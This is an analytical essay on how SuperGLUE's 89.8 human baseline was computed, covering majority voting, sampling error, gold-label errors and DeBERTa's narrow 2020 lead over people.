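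A majority vote can raise accuracy substantially. If five people each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, all five are right on 33% of questions, exactly four on 41% and exactly three on 20%, so the majority is right on 94%. If WiC had used a majority vote and got that result, its human score would have been 94 instead of 80, and the overall score would have been 91.6.

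In practice the gain would be smaller, because people tend to get the same questions wrong. There is a hint of this in the 50 WiC questions that two annotators both answered, where they agreed 80% of the time. Two people who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes should agree on only 68% of yes/no questions, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If each annotator was right on 80% of the shared questions, both were wrong on about 10%, not 4%.

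Fifty questions allow only a rough estimate. Under the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model in which some questions are harder than others, a five-person majority with that much overlap would score about 84%. SuperGLUE's human average would then be 90.2, much closer to the published figure.

Voting also helps explain the perfect scores on COPA and WSC, since two of the five workers could answer any question wrong without lowering the score. Nangia and Bowman cite a 2015 study by David Bender in which crowdworkers averaged 92.1% on the original Winograd schemas. Five independent workers with that accuracy would be expected to give a wrong majority answer on fewer than one of WSC's 146 questions. Bender used different questions, so his result doesn't show how well individual workers did on WSC, but each could have made several mistakes and the group could still have scored 100.

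*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to justify summarising human performance with a figure that is neither the average nor the measure they use for the model. Wang and colleagues say only that they modelled their procedure on the GLUE study. SuperGLUE's 89.8 combines two kinds of human score. Majority voting is a reasonable way to measure what a group of people can do together, but WiC's creators averaged individual scores, which measures how well people do on their own.

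### How precise the average is

A score based on only 100 questions depends partly on which questions happen to be sampled. BoolQ's 89.0 has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of about 3 points, and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 81 to 94. The standard error is about 1 point for RTE, which used 500 questions, and 0.3 for ReCoRD, which used 10,000. People made no mistakes on COPA, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is too low. If the majority were wrong on 3% of all such questions, a sample of 100 would still contain no mistakes about 5% of the time.

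CB's accuracy of 98.9% is odd, because 100 scored answers can only give a whole-number percentage. If no more than 100 answers were scored, the figure fits one mistake in 87 to 95 answers. The F1 of 95.8 also fits a single mistake, if it involved the rare label "unknown" and the sample contained only four or five examples of that label. So it seems that 5 to 13 of the 100 examples did not count towards the score.

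This is an inference from the rounding, and Wang and colleagues do not mention any missing examples. The missing examples may have been ties, since five votes among three labels can split two, two and one. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they handled ties. In the GLUE study, Nangia and Bowman broke ties on MNLI by choosing the label more common in the development set. Leaving out ties would raise the human score, since people disagree most on hard examples. If all the missing examples had counted as mistakes, accuracy would have been between 86% and 94%.

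The standard error of the overall average is roughly 0.6 points. It comes from squaring the eight tasks' standard errors, adding the squares, taking the square root and dividing by eight. The published numbers aren't enough to calculate the standard errors for CB and MultiRC exactly, so the estimate assumes 2 points for each. It assumes 1 point for COPA and none for WSC, where workers answered the whole test set. It also assumes that the questions are random samples and that errors on different tasks are independent.

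Under these assumptions, a 95% confidence interval for the average is about 88.6 to 91.0. The interval reflects only random variation in which questions people answered. Another group of workers, clearer instructions or a different voting rule could move the score further. Scoring MultiRC by F1 alone would raise the average by 1.9 points, about three times the standard error.

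## What a model score above 89.8 shows

Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human baseline on 29 December 2020, less than twenty months after the first SuperGLUE preprint. It would be natural to conclude that DeBERTa understood English better than people did, but that conclusion depends on five premises:

1. People and models answered comparable test questions.
2. They had comparable preparation.
3. The human score is close to what people can do.
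4. The gold labels are correct.
5. The average over the eight tasks tracks how well someone or something understands language.

DeBERTa is a useful case for testing them because its lead was small and He, Liu and colleagues (2020) published its score on every task.

### DeBERTa's lead, task by task

A single DeBERTa model scored 89.9, and its lead over the human score was less than a tenth of a point before rounding. By 6 January 2021, a DeBERTa ensemble, which pools the answers of several trained models, had reached 90.3, and Google's T5 + Meena had reached 90.2. The table compares the DeBERTa ensemble with people, averaging the two metrics on CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD as SuperGLUE does.

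| Task | DeBERTa ensemble | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 90.4 | 89.0 | +1.4 |
| CB | 96.65 | 97.35 | −0.7 |
| COPA | 98.4 | 100.0 | −1.6 |
| MultiRC | 75.95 | 66.85 | +9.1 |
| ReCoRD | 94.3 | 91.5 | +2.8 |
| RTE | 93.2 | 93.6 | −0.4 |
| WiC | 77.5 | 80.0 | −2.5 |
| WSC | 95.9 | 100.0 | −4.1 |
| **Average** | **90.3** | **89.8** | **+0.5** |

DeBERTa led on three tasks and people led on five. Its lead on MultiRC alone added 1.1 points to its average, more than twice its final margin over people. Averaged over the other seven tasks, people were ahead by 0.7 points. Scoring MultiRC by F1 alone would have cut DeBERTa's overall lead to 0.2 points.

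People scored 100 on COPA and WSC, so a model can at best tie them on those tasks. DeBERTa got 8 of the 500 COPA questions and 6 of the 146 WSC questions wrong, which lowered its overall average by 0.7 points relative to people. It had to make up those points on other tasks, and MultiRC had the most room because its human score was the lowest. If luck helped people get a perfect score on their sample of 100 COPA questions, it put the model at a disadvantage.

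Pengcheng He and colleagues called the result a milestone but wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding. Bowman told VentureBeat in January 2021 that the result reflected real innovations in machine learning, but that he saw "no reason to believe" that SuperGLUE could detect further progress, beyond a small remaining margin. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021), which Bowman co-wrote, describes DeBERTa as having reached "parity with human annotators". Parity is the better word because DeBERTa led the human score by only 0.5 points, and that score has a standard error of about 0.6.

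### Different questions, different preparation

According to Tedeschi and colleagues, the most glaring problem is that people and systems were mostly scored on different sets of questions. On BoolQ, for example, people answered 100 of the 3,245 test questions, or 3%. But a random sample only makes the human score less precise, without raising or lowering it on average.

The objection is stronger for MultiRC. Nothing suggests that the subset of questions used for its human scores was a random sample. If those questions were harder than the rest, the comparison favours the model, and if they were easier, it favours people. Since DeBERTa's overall lead depends on MultiRC, this gap in the evidence matters more than the 3% on BoolQ.

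People and DeBERTa differed far more in their preparation than in the questions they answered. SuperGLUE's own annotators could practise on up to 30 examples per task, while DeBERTa had 9,427 training examples for BoolQ and about 100,000 for ReCoRD. DeBERTa led on the three tasks with the most training data, if MultiRC's training set is counted in candidate answers. People led on the other five, including CB, COPA and WSC, which have fewer than 600 training examples each.

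Eight tasks are too few to prove that training data made the difference, especially since humans scored perfectly on COPA and WSC, where no model could beat them. Still, the pattern fits the view of He and colleagues that the main remaining human advantage is the ability to take on a new task with little or no demonstration. A score obtained after fine-tuning on thousands of examples doesn't measure that ability. A defender of the comparison could answer that SuperGLUE was built to test systems after training, and that users care about how well the trained system does the job.

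Tedeschi and colleagues also point to pay, which ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 on the tasks that Wang and colleagues annotated themselves. They suggest that low pay may help explain why systems are so far ahead of people on ReCoRD, and that the unknown pay on MultiRC may help explain people's mistakes there. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying pay. DeBERTa also beat people on BoolQ, where the annotators earned the top rate.

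### How well people could do

DeBERTa's lead adds up to 4.0 points across the eight tasks, so a human score 4 points higher on any one task would have erased it. A majority vote on WiC could have done this, since it would probably have scored about 84 instead of 80.

On the other hand, DeBERTa's advantage over a typical annotator working alone may have been larger than 0.5 points, because most of the human scores come from pooled answers. Pooling the human answers is not unfair to DeBERTa, though, since its score of 90.3 also comes from an ensemble.

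For some questions, it is unclear what a good human score would be. At a Danish language-technology conference in 2022, Tedeschi and colleagues asked 25 participants to judge six WiC pairs. One pair was "the line was dead", about a phone call, and "a dedicated line". The gold label marks "line" as having the same meaning in both; 11 participants agreed and 14 did not. Across all six pairs, the majority matched the gold label three times, and 52% of individual votes matched it, about what guessing would give.

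The six pairs were probably not typical. The majority disagreed with the gold label on three of them, all of which appear in the same paper's list of problematic examples, and WiC's original annotators matched the label on 80% of randomly chosen questions. Tedeschi and colleagues don't say how many of the participants were native speakers of English. The experiment is good evidence that some WiC pairs have no clear answer, but it can't show how common such pairs are.

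Better records would settle some of this. Besides details of the participants, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to report the testing conditions and any important differences between the human test and the model's. SuperGLUE meets these requests only in part:

| What the standard asks for | What is on record for SuperGLUE |
|---|---|
| Number of people | Four each for WiC and MultiRC and 2,257 for ReCoRD, but no number for BoolQ, CB, COPA or WSC |
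| Recruitment | The platform, for every task except WiC |
| Testing conditions | Instructions, practice and pay for the four new tasks, but no pay rate for MultiRC |
| Differences from the model's test | A table note that MultiRC's human scores come from a subset |

The missing information about SuperGLUE's annotation limits what anyone can now conclude from the score. SuperGLUE did describe its annotation in some detail for its time, and it would be unfair to fault a 2019 benchmark for not meeting a standard from 2025. Tedeschi and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers also publish each annotator's answers. Anyone could then recalculate the human score with a different voting rule, instead of having to estimate what a majority would have scored on WiC.

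### Errors in the gold labels

One BoolQ question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. According to the passage, shower gel is "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute" for shampoo. The answer should be no, but the gold label is yes, so a person who reads the passage correctly is marked wrong.

A MultiRC question asks how old the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt was when he died, and the article gives his age as 81. The dataset marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as right, and "81" and "80" as wrong. Someone who correctly accepts both answers of 81 and rejects both answers of 80 is marked wrong on two of these four candidates and can't get the exact-match point.

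If mistakes like these are random, they lower both the human and the model score, because neither people nor models could work out from the article that "81" is wrong and "80 years old" is right. They give a model an advantage only if they follow a pattern that it can learn from the training data and that people don't know about.

MultiRC probably has such patterns. In one example, two men in a film plot discuss a pair of murders, and the question asks who the two intended victims are. The dataset accepts answers that name only one victim as well as the answer that names both. Tedeschi and colleagues report that cases like this are very frequent. A model can learn from the 5,100 training questions to accept partial answers that a careful person might well reject.

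Models also passed the human score on MultiRC suspiciously early. Facebook's RoBERTa scored 68.5 on it, compared with 66.85 for people, when its overall average was only 84.6. *Optimal Subarchitecture Extraction For BERT* (2020) describes Bort, a smaller version of BERT that scored 68.9 on MultiRC but only 49.4 on ReCoRD, where people scored 91.5. It is hard to believe that Bort read better than people on one task and so much worse on the other. The paper also reports that MultiRC's training, development and test sets all contain many typos, as well as ill-posed questions, ambiguous answers and questions unrelated to the text.

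Google's researchers had raised a similar suspicion in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), when their T5 model averaged 88.9 and beat people by a wide margin on MultiRC and ReCoRD. They suggested that the metrics on these two tasks "may be biased towards machine-made predictions" but did not explain how. On MultiRC, exact match does widen the gap, since DeBERTa led people by 11.8 points on exact match and by 6.4 on F1. On ReCoRD, the two metrics give nearly the same result, so a human score based on one low-paid worker per question seems a more likely cause.

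Some of the alleged errors are debatable. In CB, a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it", and the gold label for "they should abolish it" is false. Tedeschi and colleagues object that not thinking something is true doesn't make it false. But CB's labels depend on what the speaker is committed to, and English speakers normally use that sentence to mean they oppose abolishing something.

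Label quality also differs greatly between datasets. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several language models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the label. This method misses a faulty question if every model agrees with its label, so their error counts are minimums.

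A review of 200 Winograd questions found five badly written ones and no wrong labels. Only 10% of the models' errors on these questions came from faults in the benchmark, compared with at least 75% on eight of the thirteen other text benchmarks reviewed. The models tested were all from January 2025 or earlier. Most of them failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it" gets full of ink, because they took "it" to mean the pen instead of the coffee.

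These were original Winograd schemas in multiple-choice form, while SuperGLUE's hidden WSC questions come from fiction. The result still makes it more credible that humans scored perfectly on WSC because its questions are clear and its answers are correct. It doesn't support the same conclusion about MultiRC. Vendrow and colleagues found that about a quarter of the questions in the three reading-comprehension datasets they checked were bad, mainly because open-ended questions have more acceptable answers than a dataset can list.

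### Whether the average tracks understanding

Even if all the labels were correct and people had done their best, the average could fail to measure general language understanding. This is a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures what its users take it to measure. Raji and colleagues note that a person who knows a language can use that knowledge in any task involving it. A benchmark could test for this by checking whether what a system learns on one task carries over to others. SuperGLUE doesn't require such transfer, because a team may fine-tune a separate copy of its model for each task.

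However, the separate copies usually start from the same pretrained model. If that model can learn eight different tasks, three of them from a few hundred examples, it must have learned something fairly general about English during pretraining.

A second concern is that models may reach correct answers by shortcuts. Tedeschi and colleagues cite studies in which BERT did nearly as well as people on entailment by relying on superficial cues, then fell to chance or below on examples where those cues led to the wrong answer. Those studies tested BERT on other datasets, so they are a reason to check DeBERTa and its successors for the same shortcuts, but they don't show that these models used them.

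SuperGLUE's entailment diagnostic set helps show whether models improved beyond the scored tasks, because tuning for it doesn't raise a team's leaderboard score. BERT scored 0.23 on it when the benchmark launched. By 2023, Google's PaLM had reached 0.73, slightly below the human score of 0.77, so the improvement did extend beyond the scored tasks.

VEGA v2, another of the five best systems at the time, has a diagnostic score of about zero and a perfect gender parity score on the leaderboard. SuperGLUE's simplest word-averaging baseline has exactly the same two scores, so VEGA's developers probably submitted placeholder answers for the diagnostics. Tedeschi and colleagues count the perfect parity score as one of six machine wins on ten tasks. Parity means little without accuracy, so a fairer count is five wins on the eight scored tasks. None of the five systems had beaten people on the other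 three, COPA, WiC and WSC.

Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence for superhuman language models in 2023. Their objections weaken the comparison between models and people, but they concede in their limitations section that they can't claim people were still better, because nobody had shown this under fair conditions. Their paper doesn't cover the much stronger models that have appeared since.

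### How researchers use the tasks now

A dataset can remain useful after models pass people on it, provided that it still separates better models from worse ones. Vania and colleagues measured this on 29 datasets with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the probability that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly:

p(θ) = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

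Here β is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models, and γ is the chance of guessing right. The steeper the curve is at the best model's ability, the more useful the question is for measuring slightly better models.

For CB the curves were nearly flat, so little more could be learned from it about strong models, though this finding rests on only 28 questions. Across the 22 datasets with a human score, the steepness of the curves correlated at just 0.21 with the gap between RoBERTa and people, so headroom below a human baseline was a poor guide to whether a dataset could still be used to distinguish strong models.

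Researchers now use several SuperGLUE tasks to compare much weaker models. BabyLM is an annual challenge to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in its smaller track. Its central question, according to Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, is how a computer can learn language from limited input, as children do. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the official 2026 evaluation fine-tunes each model on BoolQ, MultiRC, RTE and WSC, and on three GLUE tasks.

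Comparing small models with one another doesn't require a human baseline, so most of the objections to the 89.8 baseline don't apply. Small models also still have room to improve on the tasks. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) lists scores of 73 on BoolQ, 72 on MultiRC and 64 on RTE for ELC-BERT, one of the best entries in an earlier round. Llama 2, a far larger model that the organisers used as a reference point, scored 12 to 17 points higher on these three tasks. WSC was less informative, since ELC-BERT, two other leading entries and the full-size RoBERTa all scored 61 or 62.
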